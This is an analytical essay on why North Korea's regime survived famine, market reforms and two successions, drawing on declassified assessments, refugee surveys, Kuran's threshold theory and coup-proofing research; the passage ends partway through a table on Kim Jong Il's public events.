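Outsiders began to doubt the regime's future before the worst of the hunger. After Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, an American diplomat called his heir, Kim Jong Il, "goofy", and Russian experts also doubted that he could hold on to power, according to files described in the South China Morning Post's *declassified 1994 files show how world powers doubted North Korea's Kim Jong-il*. By February 1996 the Clinton administration thought North Korea might be in the early stages of a collapse like those in Eastern Europe in 1989 (the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trying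 to Prevent Tailspin by North Korea*). The Defense Intelligence Agency rated the country's chance of surviving in its current state for 15 years as "low-to-moderate" (The Spokesman-Review's *Future Of N. Korea In Peril, Agency Says*). In 1997 General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in Korea, said North Korea would "disintegrate".

The best-documented forecast is the CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998), the record of a late-1997 panel that included serving and retired officials, military officers and academic specialists. Their guesses at how long the regime could last ranged from two to ten years, and most doubted that it could survive beyond five. The regime was still in power in 2007, when the longest of those guesses ran out.

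The panel said it was not trying to predict the future, and much of what it said was right. It saw no serious threat to Kim Jong Il's control and expected him to refuse major reform. It noted that the regime did not base its claim to rule on economic success. It also thought China would keep the country alive, South Korea dreaded the cost of reunification, and about $300 million a year in extra foreign currency would cover the most urgent needs.

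The panel expected collapse anyway because it assumed that:

- only reforms that endangered the regime could stop the economy's decline;
- foreign governments would not keep sending minimal aid for more than a few years;
- continued decline would sooner or later produce "some catalyst" that brought the regime down.

The assumption about aid was wrong, since South Korea soon became much more generous. The first assumption looked reasonable at the time, although the report's own appendix described daily markets in most major cities where many people were already getting their food. The last assumption was the weakest, because the panel never settled on who would overthrow Kim or how, and seems to have assumed that economic failure would lead to political failure on its own.

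The fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 probably encouraged the expectation that North Korea's would fall too. Some panelists argued that North Korea's industrial economy was more like those of Eastern Europe than like China's or Vietnam's. But the closer precedents for a government that was starving its people were the Soviet Union in 1932–34 and China in 1958–62. Haggard and Noland cite figures of at least 7 million deaths in the first famine and 30 million in the second, and neither Stalin nor Mao lost power.

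Some analysts did not assume that hunger would lead to revolt. A State Department assessment from late 1996, summarized by the National Security Archive (2006), which publishes declassified records, concluded that the shortage was not causing the regime serious political problems. But David Straub, a former American diplomat, recalled colleagues predicting that North Korea would last only a few months to two years, which he blamed on wishful thinking. Such predictions continued after the famine. In 2003 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said the country was "teetering on the edge of economic collapse".

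### What a would-be rebel was up against

Hungry people can bring down a government only by acting together, which was extraordinarily difficult in North Korea. Every household belongs to an *inminban*, a neighborhood unit of 30 to 50 families under an official who watches for anything improper. The police support this official with surprise searches, and party officials keep watch in factories and colleges. Several security agencies also run informers. Byman and Lind quote a rule of thumb that two people who trust each other may discuss sensitive matters, but nobody can say anything once a third person joins them.

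A revolt also needs organizers, who in other countries have often been students, clergy, workers or business owners. North Korea had no independent clergy or business class, and the party ran the students' league and every other association, so people had nowhere outside its control to learn to trust each other. Poland's communist government, by contrast, had faced both the Catholic Church and the independent trade union Solidarity.

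Anyone who tried to revolt risked their family as well as themselves, and the state had already used songbun to place many of the people with the oldest grievances in remote districts.

The famine did weaken some of these controls. In 1996 growing numbers of people left their home provinces to look for food without the required permit. That December Kim Jong Il complained of chaos and disorder and ordered officials to stop it. The state opened improvised detention centers for people it caught on the move. Many of those who left home went on to China, where refugees may have numbered 100,000 or more in the early 2000s.

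The refugees' departure probably helped the regime. Most came from the northeast, where people had the most reason to revolt, and once across the border they could no longer join a protest at home. But they also carried news back and forth, which threatened the government more slowly.

There were some signs of open resistance, though none of it is known to have spread. Unconfirmed reports of food riots emerged in 1993. According to a defector whom Natsios interviewed, Kim tried to close the farmers' markets after his father's death but gave up because of unrest in the cities. Natsios also reports that secret police uncovered a plot by army officers in the city of Hamhung in 1995.

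### Ten people and a protest

*Now Out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, offers a theory of why unrest so often fails to spread and why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including many who took part. People living under a repressive government hide what they think, so nobody knows how many others want it gone. Kuran supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. Thresholds are lower for angry people and higher for those with a lot to lose. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out similar arithmetic for riots.

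In a group of ten people, each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. If the thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 protests alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two protesters are enough for the next person, and soon all ten are protesting.

Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 1 the night before. The first protester goes out alone. Everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting before they join, so the protest ends there. The eight people who stayed home are as discontented as they were in the first case.

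| Situation | Thresholds | Protesters, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 1, 2, 3 … 10 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 1 | 0, 2, 3 … 9 | 1, then no more |
| After that arrest, hunger lowers each threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 2 … 8 | 1, 2, 3 … 9 |
| Nobody is arrested, but fear for relatives raises every threshold by one | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | none |

In North Korea, informers find the people who would join a protest early. Collective punishment raises everyone's threshold for joining, so there may be nobody willing to go first. Censorship hides the protests that do start, and a person in Pyongyang who never hears of a riot in Hamhung cannot be encouraged by it. Hunger has the opposite effect, because it makes people angrier and gives them less to lose. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and no outsider could measure either.

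The example also helps explain the forecasters' mistake. The first two crowds differ by one person out of ten, and an observer who interviewed the other nine would find no difference. For the same reason, the theory is hard to test, since once the outcome is known it can explain a revolution or the lack of one equally well. The theory shows that a starving population can stay quiet without being loyal, but it does not establish whether North Koreans were in fact disloyal.

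### Fear, belief, exhaustion or foreign food

The best evidence on that question comes from refugees, and it has serious biases. The refugees researchers interviewed in China in the late 1990s came disproportionately from the northeast, had given up on life at home, and were strong enough to leave. Researchers could not interview the dead or people in camps, who would include most of those who had tried to protest and failed. The North Korean writer Jang Mi says in NK Insider's *Why North Korea has not collapsed* that, as far as Jang knows, nobody who spoke out is still alive.

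Belief in the leadership may be one reason people did not revolt. According to the State Department's 1996 assessment, people saw the hunger as one more result of imperialist designs on their country. But refugees told Natsios that the famine had undermined support for the leadership. People who had left would be expected to say so, so their accounts are little evidence of opinion in Pyongyang, though they are some evidence of opinion in the northeast. Natsios found that even there, people who had stopped believing usually expressed their anger through corruption and black-market trading. Belief may therefore have kept the better-fed parts of the country quiet, but it cannot explain why disillusioned people did not rebel.

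It is also hard to tell belief from caution. Jang describes a friend who loved South Korean dramas, spent three years in the army and then said at a reunion that hard times were all the more reason to trust the Party. Jang took this for a real conversion, and it may have been, but it was also the only safe thing to say with several people listening.

Exhaustion certainly helped prevent a revolt. People who spend all day looking for food have little time for politics, and Jang recalls that those who trusted the state to provide were the ones who died. Refugee interviews probably understate the exhaustion, because the weakest never reached China. But it cannot have been the whole reason, since many hungry people still walked long distances, traded, and farmed steep mountain plots at the risk of punishment.

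Of the explanations for why no revolt came, foreign food aid is the most uncomfortable for outsiders, because some donors gave it partly to keep the regime standing. From 1995 to 1998 donors sent around 2.2 million tons of grain, about 14% of what the country ate. A State Department briefing from December 1996, published by the National Security Archive, said that Washington and Seoul had "cooperated to prevent the precipitate collapse of the DPRK" because of the military risks and the cost. Both governments had fought a war against the regime and would have been glad to see it gone, but their fear of a sudden collapse was stronger.

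Aid came too late to be the main reason there was no revolt. Rations stopped in the northeast in 1994, and foreign food did not arrive in volume until 1996. Even then, little of it seems to have reached people there through official channels. In the Johns Hopkins survey, only 5.7% of people in North Hamgyong province relied mainly on the public distribution system, which handled most of the aid, while 39% relied on farmers' markets. Aid did help indirectly. Some of it leaked into the markets, and Natsios estimates that foreign food lowered prices there by 25% to 35%. Aid also let the government spend its own money on other things. Haggard and Noland doubt that withholding aid would have brought the regime down, and they are probably right, since the northeast had already starved for two years without revolting.

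The remaining explanation is fear, which Jang considers the main support of the system. But North Koreans were not too frightened to break the law. After the government announced in January 1996 that it would immediately execute anyone who stole food or animals, people went on hiding grain, bribing soldiers and crossing the border. They did not protest, however. A farmer who hides a sack of corn can eat it whatever the neighbors do, but a protester gains nothing unless many others join, and cannot know beforehand whether they will. The state could still prevent people from acting together, even though it failed to stop them from disobeying individually. This fits Kuran's account better than it fits simple terror.

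The army and security services that enforced those rules had priority for food, as did residents of Pyongyang, and the CIA expected most of them to get enough. Still, American officials saw signs of malnutrition in army units and among mid-level bureaucrats (Los Angeles Times' *Future of North Korea May Become Clinton's Biggest Foreign Policy Test*), and Hwang's informant counted 50,000 party members among the dead of 1995. But there is no evidence that a large body of troops or police ever refused to obey.

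In January 1998, according to a defector, the government told families that they were now responsible for feeding themselves. Most had been doing so for years, through markets that Kim Jong Il had denounced as unsocialist. The state has since regained much of its control over food. Noland (2024) found the food system moving back toward the state-dominated model of the early 1990s, and warned that relief agencies could face the same problems in the next food crisis as in the last.

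## Markets and foreign media as pressure from below

Many outsiders who did not expect hungry North Koreans to revolt still expected trade to weaken the state slowly. They thought people who earned their own living would need the party less, and merchants who brought in Chinese goods would also bring in foreign films and news. For a while this seemed to be happening. In the winter of 2009–10, public anger appears to have helped force the government to abandon an attack on the markets. After 2020 the government attacked them again, more gradually, and so far it has succeeded.

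### How trade replaced the ration

The government continued to tolerate the markets, or *jangmadang*, after the famine. But according to 38 North's *Reform or Retrenchment* (2010), it never embraced them or properly connected them to its banks or public finances.

A market stall was about 80 centimeters wide. The merchant paid a fee to the market's management office, bought mostly Chinese stock at her own risk, and set her own prices. *North Korea's Economy Seen Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (2)* (2026), by Asiapress, a Japanese news agency with informants inside the country, attributes many North Koreans' gradual escape from hunger after 2000 mainly to private trade.

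Women did much of the trading because the state requires men and unmarried women to work at state workplaces but exempts married women. These workplaces often pay little or nothing, and former residents told OHCHR that many men paid their employers for permission to stay away and earn money elsewhere. Surveys of refugees generally found that most household income came from such private activity. The surveys probably overstate the national share, since refugees came mainly from the provinces along the Chinese border, where trade was easiest.

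The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) noted that traders could use market money to bribe their way out of most nonpolitical trouble. Women traders had also reportedly staged effective protests when officials restricted their access to the markets. But these disputes were local, and the first nationwide test came in 2009.

### The currency revaluation of 2009

At 11 a.m. on November 30, 2009, officials announced that the country would replace its money, starting at 2 p.m. that day and finishing on December 6. People would get one new won for every 100 old ones. According to RANE (2009), the government kept the plan so secret that foreign diplomats learned of it only after noticing many shops had closed.

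The harm came from a limit on how much cash people could exchange, since taking two zeros off a currency does no harm if prices and savings shrink together. The first reported limit was 100,000 old won, per person in some reports and per household in others. RANE put this at about two years' official salary, but it was a small sum for anyone who traded. The Korea Economic Institute valued even the later limit of 500,000 won at $200 or less on the unofficial market. On these figures, an official salary was worth less than $2 a month.

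Under the first limit, a trader with 2 million old won in cash, for example, could exchange 100,000 of it for 1,000 new won, and the other 95% became worthless. Under the later terms she could exchange 500,000 and put more in a bank, but to deposit more than a million she had to show that she had earned it legitimately, which was difficult for traders whose business was only partly legal.

State employees did much better, at least on paper. *Dollarization in North Korea* (2017), a study based on a survey of refugees, gives the exchange rate for wages as one to one, so a worker who had earned 3,000 old won a month would now earn 3,000 new won, a hundredfold raise. The revaluation moved purchasing power from traders to state employees without putting any more goods in the shops.

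The government was fairly open about its purpose. *The Winter of Their Discontent* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) quotes a central bank official as saying that the measure was meant to curb private trade and that the country was "not moving toward a free market economy". According to one report cited by East Asia Forum (2010), Kim Jong Il had issued a directive that September saying that the plan and the market could not coexist. The government probably also wanted to reduce inflation, but inflation got much worse. A dollar cost 30 new won on the black market in early December and 530 by the end of January, according to WSWS (2010), a socialist news site. The trader's 1,000 new won therefore fell from about $33 to less than $2 in two months.

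### How the government backed down

The authorities made their first concession within two weeks, raising the limit to 500,000 won. The Taipei Times (2009) relayed a press report that merchants in Hamhung had rioted on December 5 and 6 and that the state had later executed 12 "masterminds", but nobody could confirm the riot or the executions. According to Amnesty International, protests in Pyongyang reportedly forced the government to ease the terms.

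Larger concessions followed. By early February, South Korea's intelligence service was reporting that the government had let the markets reopen. Radio Free Asia's *Apology Issued for Currency Gaffe* reported an official apology that month, which is extraordinary in a country whose leaders are supposed not to make mistakes. Noland, who had predicted in January that the market would come back, described the government as "in retreat".

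The state also blamed Pak Nam-gi, the 77-year-old head of the party's finance and planning department, who vanished from state media in January. In March, unnamed sources told South Korean journalists that the state had executed him for "deliberately ruining the national economy" as the son of a big landowner. The same sources said most North Koreans thought he was a scapegoat, according to The Korea Times' *NK Official Executed Over Currency Reform* (2010). The Irish Times' *Pyongyang executes finance officials over economic crisis* reported that a firing squad had shot a deputy chief of the state planning commission with him.

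This is the best evidence that ordinary North Koreans can make their rulers change course, but it is weaker than it looks. State shops could not supply the food that the markets had sold, and that shortage was probably reason enough to reopen the markets even if nobody had complained. But the shortage does not explain the apology or the choice of a culprit, which suggest that the leadership was worried about what people thought.

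Kuran's theory of thresholds helps explain why anger over the revaluation was more dangerous to the government than hunger had been. Hunger had arrived unevenly over several years, and people could hide how much they blamed the government. The revaluation took savings from people all over the country in the same week. Everyone who lost money knew that their neighbors had too, and so had good reason to think that others were angry.

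This was a small correction. Traders got their markets back but not their savings. Kim Jong Il stayed in power and chose his son to succeed him, and the political police and the camps continued as before. The most lasting effect may have been on which currency people used. *Dollarization in North Korea* describes a massive flight afterwards from the won to dollars and Chinese yuan, which the government could not cancel.

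### Foreign films and the Soviet precedent

Kim Jong Un's government tolerated the markets and helped them expand for most of his first decade in power. It also gave factory managers more power and set up special economic zones. Foreign films and dramas spread along with the trade. By the mid-2010s, surveys of defectors suggested that perhaps half of North Koreans regularly consumed foreign media.

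In 2017 Thae Yong-ho, a former deputy ambassador to London who had defected, told the US Congress that the markets were Kim's weak point. He said that outside information had brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and that it was now "possible to think about civilian uprising" in North Korea.

T.S. Allen, an American military intelligence officer, replied in an essay for the Modern War Institute that about half of the Soviet Union's urban population had listened to Western radio since the 1960s, but their private doubts had little effect for decades. Those doubts began to matter only when the economy faltered, the army disintegrated and separatist movements grew under weak leaders. Allen thought a similar crisis unlikely in North Korea and saw little hope of change as long as the security services stayed loyal.

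Both arguments fit the Soviet collapse, for which information may have been necessary but not sufficient. Allen made the better prediction about North Korea, though partly for the wrong reasons. Allen expected the country to keep growing through limited reform, as China had, but the government reversed much of the reform and nobody could stop it.

### The state takes back the trade

The reversal began before the pandemic. Human Rights Watch found that the government began centralizing control of cross-border trade after talks with the United States collapsed in 2019. On January 30, 2020, the government closed the border because of COVID-19. It later ordered guards to shoot anyone who entered the border zone without permission, and Liberty in North Korea, a group that helps refugees, cites reports of at least 14 people killed between September 2020 and July 2022. The number of escapees reaching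 South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021 and was still only 223 in 2025. Most of those who arrived after the border closed had left North Korea before then.

Chinese goods stopped coming, which ruined many merchants, and the government used the interruption to rebuild state stores. When trade with China recovered, the government kept its restrictions on imports of consumer goods. Domestic factories now have to supply state stores first. Merchants must buy most of their stock from those stores at prices the stores set, and register what they sell and for how much. This account comes from six Asiapress informants in four northern cities, so it may not hold for the whole country.

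Grain matters most, because a government that controls food can punish people without arresting them. Around January 2023 the authorities banned the sale of rice and corn in the markets and moved it to state grain shops, but they did not bring back rations for everyone. As OHCHR put it, the government "became the retailer of grain", and it took over the sale of medicine in a similar way. Selling grain costs the state less than feeding the population. People still have to buy their food, and they now have fewer ways to earn money. Escapees told the UN office that people had died of hunger between 2021 and 2023, and that even Pyongyang had severe shortages.

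The 2009 attack on the markets failed within months, but this one has lasted, probably in part because the government moved in steps, each of which hurt some traders while leaving others in business. The government also had an alternative source of supply this time, though a poor one, and a pandemic to justify the first restrictions. Closing the border cut off both the merchants' stock and their escape route. There is no sign that the government has had to retreat from the grain monopoly as it did from the revaluation.

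People can still sometimes get officials to correct abuses of the rules. In October 2026 a woman from a village near Hoeryong, in the northeast, tried to take 30 kilograms of corn to her daughter in town. Anyone may carry up to 15 kilograms out of the countryside, and she had the papers for more, but soldiers at a checkpoint confiscated it all. She complained to the city's party committee that the soldiers had broken the rules of the grain monopoly, but she did not challenge the monopoly itself. The committee opened an investigation of the military unit six days later, according to Asiapress' *＜Inside N. Korea＞ “This is going too far!”* (2026).

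### Laws against foreign culture

While it was taking back trade, the government passed three laws to keep out foreign ideas:

- The Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture (2020) punishes anyone who watches, hears or keeps South Korean films, books or songs with five to ten years of forced labor, or more in severe cases. People who distribute large amounts of material from "hostile countries", or organize group viewings, can face the death penalty.
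- The Youth Education Guarantee Law (2021) extended the campaign to young people's behavior and culture.
- The Law on Protecting the Pyongyang Cultural Language (2023) bans South Korean expressions and ways of speaking. It also allows the death penalty.

People caught with foreign media do not always receive the punishment set by law. In 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* (2026), three escapees said the punishment depends on what people watched, who their families are, how the case reached the central party and the time of year, since officials are stricter around the leaders' birthdays. All three had left the country by 2016, before the new laws. OHCHR's more recent witnesses said bribery had become a less reliable way to avoid punishment.

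### Phones and executions

By 2022, 50% to 80% of North Koreans may have owned a mobile phone. The phones cannot reach the internet and run only approved applications, but people use them for trade, payments, games and weather reports. The state also uses them to monitor and censor users. Fortune (2025), citing a BBC investigation, reported that a handset smuggled out in 2024 by the Seoul-based outlet Daily NK took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a file that only officials could open. The handset also replaced common South Korean words with approved ones.

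Newer phones offer more attractive services in exchange for surveillance. Raphael Kahan (2026), in *The Scariest Smartphone in the World*, summarized a Washington Post investigation of phones that let users order taxis and medicine while secretly recording their screens. In October 2026 NK Insider reported that the government had loosened its restrictions on words, but not on "Korea" or "unification". Earlier markets had helped people escape the state's attention, but shopping by phone leaves a record of each purchase.

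Inspectors also search homes and campuses. In August 2026, after arresting seven students at Kim Chaek University of Technology for building a tool to get around the state's firewall, the authorities ordered nationwide searches of students' laptops and phones. Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026) cites Daily NK for this and for a report that the state publicly executed two students in Haeju that May. The two had run a secret video club, passed films to other students and written notes criticizing government policy. Four young men whom inspectors caught watching similar films in Sinuiju got a term of labor training. The difference in punishment suggests that the state fears people who organize viewing for others more than those who only watch.

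*Mapping North Korea’s Executions Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), by the Transitional Justice Working Group, tried to measure the change. The Seoul-based human rights group used interviews with escapees and reports from five news outlets with sources inside the country to compare the 1,783 days before the border closure with the 1,783 days after it.

| Offense | Cases before | Cases after | People condemned before | People condemned after |
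|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign culture, religion and "superstition" | 4 | 14 | 7 | 38 |
| Mostly political offenses | 4 | 13 | 4 | 28 |
| Murder | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| All offenses | 30 | 65 | 44 | 153 |

These figures make the increase look larger than it was. The earlier period begins in March 2015, just after a wave of executions in Kim Jong Un's first three years. The group documented 79 cases between December 2011, when he took power, and the border closure, or about 10 a year, and 65 after it, or about 13 a year. Cases involving foreign culture and religion rose from about two a year to three. The totals are minimums, and nearly all the recent cases rest on anonymous sources, because only seven of the group's 880 interviewees left after the border closed. Still, escapees independently told OHCHR that executions for distributing foreign media had increased from 2020, so it is fairly certain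 that executions rose, but not by how much.

Outside governments have meanwhile reduced the supply of information to North Koreans. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2026) reported that the United States had cut funding for independent broadcasts into the country and that South Korea had scaled back its own programs.

### Whether markets made the state less totalitarian

The argument that markets and foreign media weakened state control rests on what people could do without being punished. Political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens wrote in Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* that "marketization from below" had eroded control at the grassroots and given citizens some economic independence. The state lost its monopoly on food and part of its monopoly on information. People could also pay bribes to get around many prohibitions. OHCHR observed that reducing corruption would leave North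 Koreans with even fewer chances to travel, find work or avoid harsh treatment.

But traders never gained the right to organize. Weekly self-criticism sessions remained compulsory, and the Transitional Justice Working Group's list of capital offenses includes forming a private group. The markets also helped the rulers by feeding people whom the state did not feed, and traders' bribes supplemented the salaries of the officials who were supposed to police them. Greitens argued that under Kim Jong Un the party-state brought the markets under regulation and taxed them, gaining both control and revenue.

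This dispute is partly about whether "totalitarian" refers to the control rulers claim or the control they actually have. North Korea's rulers never stopped claiming total control, but they had less control in 2015 than before the famine. By 2025 OHCHR was again describing "total control", and wrote that no other population in today's world lived under such restrictions. The speed of the reversal suggests that the earlier freedom had depended heavily on the government's tolerance.

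The state's control is still not total. People go on watching forbidden films despite the risk, and OHCHR found a strong desire for change among the young. An expert quoted in DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026) described many children of the elite as "addicted" to smuggled South Korean pop culture and American action movies. An escapee interviewed by 38 North recalled a group of children caught watching South Korean dramas. The case reached the central party, but the children escaped severe punishment because of who their parents were.

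## Coups, purges and succession inside the ruling elite

Kim Jong Un can grant or withdraw many favors, including leniency toward officials' children, and the people who receive them are also best placed to remove him. A coup might need only a few dozen officers with tanks, whereas a revolt needs thousands of people acting together. Even so, there is no good evidence that anyone inside the elite has seriously threatened a Kim since the critics of 1956.

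### Why joining a plot is a bad bet

Byman and Lind thought the Kims stay in power with the same tools as dictators elsewhere. An officer who hears of a plot has to compare his present life with what he would gain if the plot succeeded and what he would suffer if it failed, and guess the odds of each. Each tool makes joining the plot less attractive.

Privileges give the elite a life worth keeping. The leader needs the support of only 200 to 5,000 people, depending on the definition, so even a poor country can afford to keep them comfortable. Under Kim Jong Il, they had good apartments in Pyongyang and special shops that sold red meat and leather shoes. The most favored got imported cars or jobs in trading companies that handled foreign currency. An office called Room 39 helped pay for this by exporting gold and, reportedly, drugs and counterfeit money. The army received a quarter or more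 of national output, by outside estimates, and its generals gained nuclear weapons, which South Korea's generals did not have.

Bought loyalty lasts only as long as the money keeps coming and nobody else offers more. In Eastern Europe, mid-ranking officers abandoned communist governments that had treated them well. The Kims have therefore also made plots hard to organize.

One way to guard against a coup is to have several security services do the same job. In 2010, nine bureaus of the party's Central Committee did intelligence work, alongside two civilian security agencies and two more inside the armed forces ministry. They reported to Kim Jong Il through different superiors, so a plotter who won over one agency still had to worry about the rest. Separate forces also protected him from the regular army. The Guard Command had about 50,000 men with tanks, artillery and aircraft, and another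 70,000 or so defended Pyongyang. Goldring and Ward (2023), in *Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession*, note that both forces are commanded outside the regular military chain.

Political officers make it hard to move troops. Bob Collins, a longtime adviser to American forces in South Korea, told The Washington Times (2024) that every officer down to company level "has a political officer on his shoulder". A large troop movement needs consent from more than one chain of command. A defector told the newspaper that Kim Jong Un had purged an army chief of staff, Ri Yong Gil, for failing to report that some units were moving. Such stories need caution, because South Korean officials said in February 2016 that Ri had been executed, and three months later he appeared in a new post.

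The Kims fill the top jobs with family members, who would probably lose them under any other ruler. Most of the rulers are relatives of the Kims or descendants of the guerrillas who fought beside Kim Il Sung. Kim Jong Il gave sensitive posts to his brother-in-law, Jang Song Thaek, and to Jang's brothers. Graduates of the Mangyongdae Revolutionary School made up 30% of the Politburo.

The last tool is shared guilt. Officers who have tortured prisoners or taken bribes cannot expect mercy from the next government, so they have a reason to defend this one. Byman and Lind based this argument on other dictatorships and did not show that it holds in North Korea, but it probably does. A new government could prosecute many people for the crimes that the UN commission described. That government might also not survive long beside a much richer South Korea, and the officers would then face South Korean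 courts.

Suppose an officer assigns a value of 0 to dying in a failed coup and 20 to a place in the new government if it succeeds. He should join only if 20 times the probability of success is greater than the value he assigns to his current position.

| What the officer faces | Life now | If the plot succeeds | If it fails | Odds he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these tools | 2 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
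| Privileges | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Privileges, and punishment of his relatives | 10 | 20 | −20 | 75% |
| Both of these, and shared guilt | 10 | 15 | −20 | 86% |

Surveillance and the guard units lower an officer's chance of success. If a plot needs ten people and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, it stays secret about 35% of the time. If more informers cut each person's chance to 80%, it stays secret about 11% of the time. If the guard units then defeat half of the plots that stay secret, about 5% of all plots succeed. An officer who needs an 86% chance of success will not join, however much he dislikes Kim.

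This explanation may have cause and effect backwards, since perhaps only strong regimes can afford so many guards and gifts. Byman and Lind conceded that the objection had merit but replied that any regime able to use these tools will do so, which leaves open how much the tools achieve. They had drawn many of their examples from the Arab world, and within a year of their article, uprisings had removed the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. North Korea was much more repressive than either country, so their prediction that the Kims would last has held up better than their general theory.

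### Plots that may not have happened

Most reports of military plots come from defectors, and nobody has confirmed any of them. While Kim Il Sung was alive, a man who said he had been an army lieutenant told The Independent that officers had tried to overthrow Kim the year before. Another story concerns officers who had studied at the Frunze Military Academy in Moscow. In its most dramatic version, they planned to fire a tank shell at the Kims during a parade in April 1992, but the defense ministry happened to send different tanks.

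Kim Kwang-jin, who worked in finance in Pyongyang and defected in 2003, told The Washington Times that he and his friends lived in terror for two or three months in 1996, during the purge of people with Russian connections. His English professor vanished because her husband, a doctor, had studied in Russia, and the state later executed the husband. Kim Kwang-jin does not think there was necessarily a plot. He thinks some of the Frunze graduates had probably talked too freely about the changes they had seen in Russia. His account is good evidence of a purge but very little evidence of a coup attempt.

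The best-known case is the Sixth Corps, stationed in the northeast, the region the famine hit hardest. The broad outline seems reliable. Some time between 1995 and 1997, forces loyal to Kim Jong Il stormed the corps headquarters in Chongjin and arrested key officers. The state executed some of them and disbanded the corps. Nobody outside the country knows how many died.

The reason is much less certain. Daily NK's *Remembering the Coup d'etat in 1996* describes a plan to start an uprising in North Hamgyong province and then march on Pyongyang, and reports that about 40 people were executed and 300 others severely punished. It gives no source for the plot. The officers may instead have quarreled with Pyongyang over profits from trade with China, which ran through their territory.

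The coup story, if true, undermines part of the usual explanation of why coups fail. Daily NK credits the failure to a system in which commanders, political officers and secret police watch one another. But in the same account, political officers led the plot, and deputy heads of the provincial police agencies were involved. People from all three groups conspired, and a fourth body, the army's security command, caught them. The regime survived because it had more groups watching for plots than the plotters could recruit from. If the officers were only fighting over smuggling profits, the affair did not test the system, though their fate presumably frightened other officers just as much.

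### What the party said it learned from the Soviet collapse

The hunt for people who had studied in Russia fits what the party was publishing at the time. *Saving Socialism* (Young, 2026) uses North Korean newspapers, magazines, books and leaders' speeches to reconstruct how the party explained the end of the Soviet Union. It identifies three lessons, about society, the army and the leadership.

North Korea's leaders concluded from the collapse of Eastern Europe that socialism has to be homegrown and closed to foreign ideas. In 1997 the party newspaper, *Rodong Sinmun*, attributed the collapse to Eastern Europe's "imported socialism". A state media article in 1999 called for a "mosquito net" in every part of social life to keep out Western culture. Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il also blamed Soviet officials who had abused their power and lost the support of the people, although their own government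 kept its officials loyal with imported cars.

North Korean writers concluded from the Soviet collapse that an army must be loyal to the party's ideas as well as well armed. North Korea's association of social scientists wrote in 2016 that the Soviet army had been unable to prevent the collapse because it was "disarmed politically and ideologically". North Korean writers also concluded that the country needed its own nuclear weapons now that Soviet protection was gone. Young thinks Gorbachev's reforms turned North Korea's largely economic nuclear program toward weapons, though historians still disagree about when and why that happened.

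The party concluded that a revolution needs an heir who will not betray it. In its account, the betrayal of Soviet socialism began when Khrushchev denounced Stalin, and Gorbachev completed it. Kim Jong Il wrote in 1995 that socialism had fallen where leaders dishonored the revolutionaries who came before them. Succession by a son who revered his father was supposed to prevent this in North Korea.

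Kim Il Sung had picked his son as successor long before the Soviet collapse in 1991, and Young accepts that the collapse only gave the party a convenient justification. The leadership may have learned from earlier successions, such as Stalin's struggle with Trotsky after Lenin died and the fall of Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. In October 1980 the editor of *Rodong Sinmun* told a Soviet journalist that the founders of Marxism had been wrong to ignore succession. But Young had no access to North Korean archives and found no conclusive evidence.

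Propaganda shows what the party wanted people to believe, which may not be what its leaders thought. The first two lessons are more likely to reflect the leaders' views because the government acted on them, placing political officers in the army and imposing long prison terms for watching South Korean films. China's Communist Party also blames the Soviet collapse on ideological decay, but it drew different conclusions about trade and travel, and no single family controls its leadership.

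### Two successions

Coup-proofing should work worst when a ruler dies. He hands out the favors and the security services report to him, so after his death officers may not know whose orders to follow. Succession has brought down or softened other regimes, and many outsiders expected it to do the same in North Korea in 1994 and 2011.

Kim Jong Il had 20 years to prepare to succeed his father, Kim Il Sung, who died in July 1994. Kim Il Sung chose him privately as heir in 1974, presented him publicly in 1980 and made him commander of the army in 1991. As head of the party department that handles appointments, Kim Jong Il could promote his own followers and read intelligence on everyone else. State media covered his inspection tours as they had previously covered only his father's, and praised his mother as a revolutionary hero.

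Kim Jong Un had about three years to prepare to succeed his father, Kim Jong Il. Until his father's stroke in August 2008, Kim Jong Un had held none of the posts that would have let him build a following. A propaganda campaign for him began in the army that December. Members of the security services swore allegiance to him in early 2009, and later that year the heads of several security bodies began reporting to him. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Scholars whom Goldring and Ward cite believe that Kim Jong Un ordered both attacks, partly to find out whether the military would obey him.

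In the summer of 2010, Byman and Lind judged that the regime had not prepared for a smooth transition. They thought Kim Jong Il had to at least name an heir and build a personality cult around him, and that if Kim died suddenly, the elite might split and the regime could collapse. Kim died in December 2011. Within days, Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Asia, wrote in the New York Times that the regime would not be able to hold together.

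Cha was wrong, but the earlier warning was conditional and may well have been right. It applied best to August 2008, when Kim Jong Il had a stroke. If it had killed him, the country would have had no designated heir, and the son he later chose was in his twenties and held no important office. The regime's survival depended on his recovery, which coup-proofing could not guarantee.

Goldring and Ward tried to find out what Kim Jong Il did with the extra time. A son who inherits power needs experienced people to run the country, but those people can also overthrow him. They theorize that the father solves this problem by promoting officials from outside his own inner circle, who owe their rise to the succession and have had little time to build networks of their own.

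They tested the theory on 1,573 public events that Kim Jong Il attended between July 1994 and November 2011, such as factory visits and military inspections. An invitation showed that a guest was in favor and raised the guest's standing. Before Kim's stroke, his inner circle consisted largely of military men, so the theory predicts that he would invite party officials more often afterward. The stroke is a useful dividing line because it was unexpected and unrelated to quarrels in the elite.

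| Type of official | Average share of events attended before the stroke | After the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 2.8% | 7.2% |
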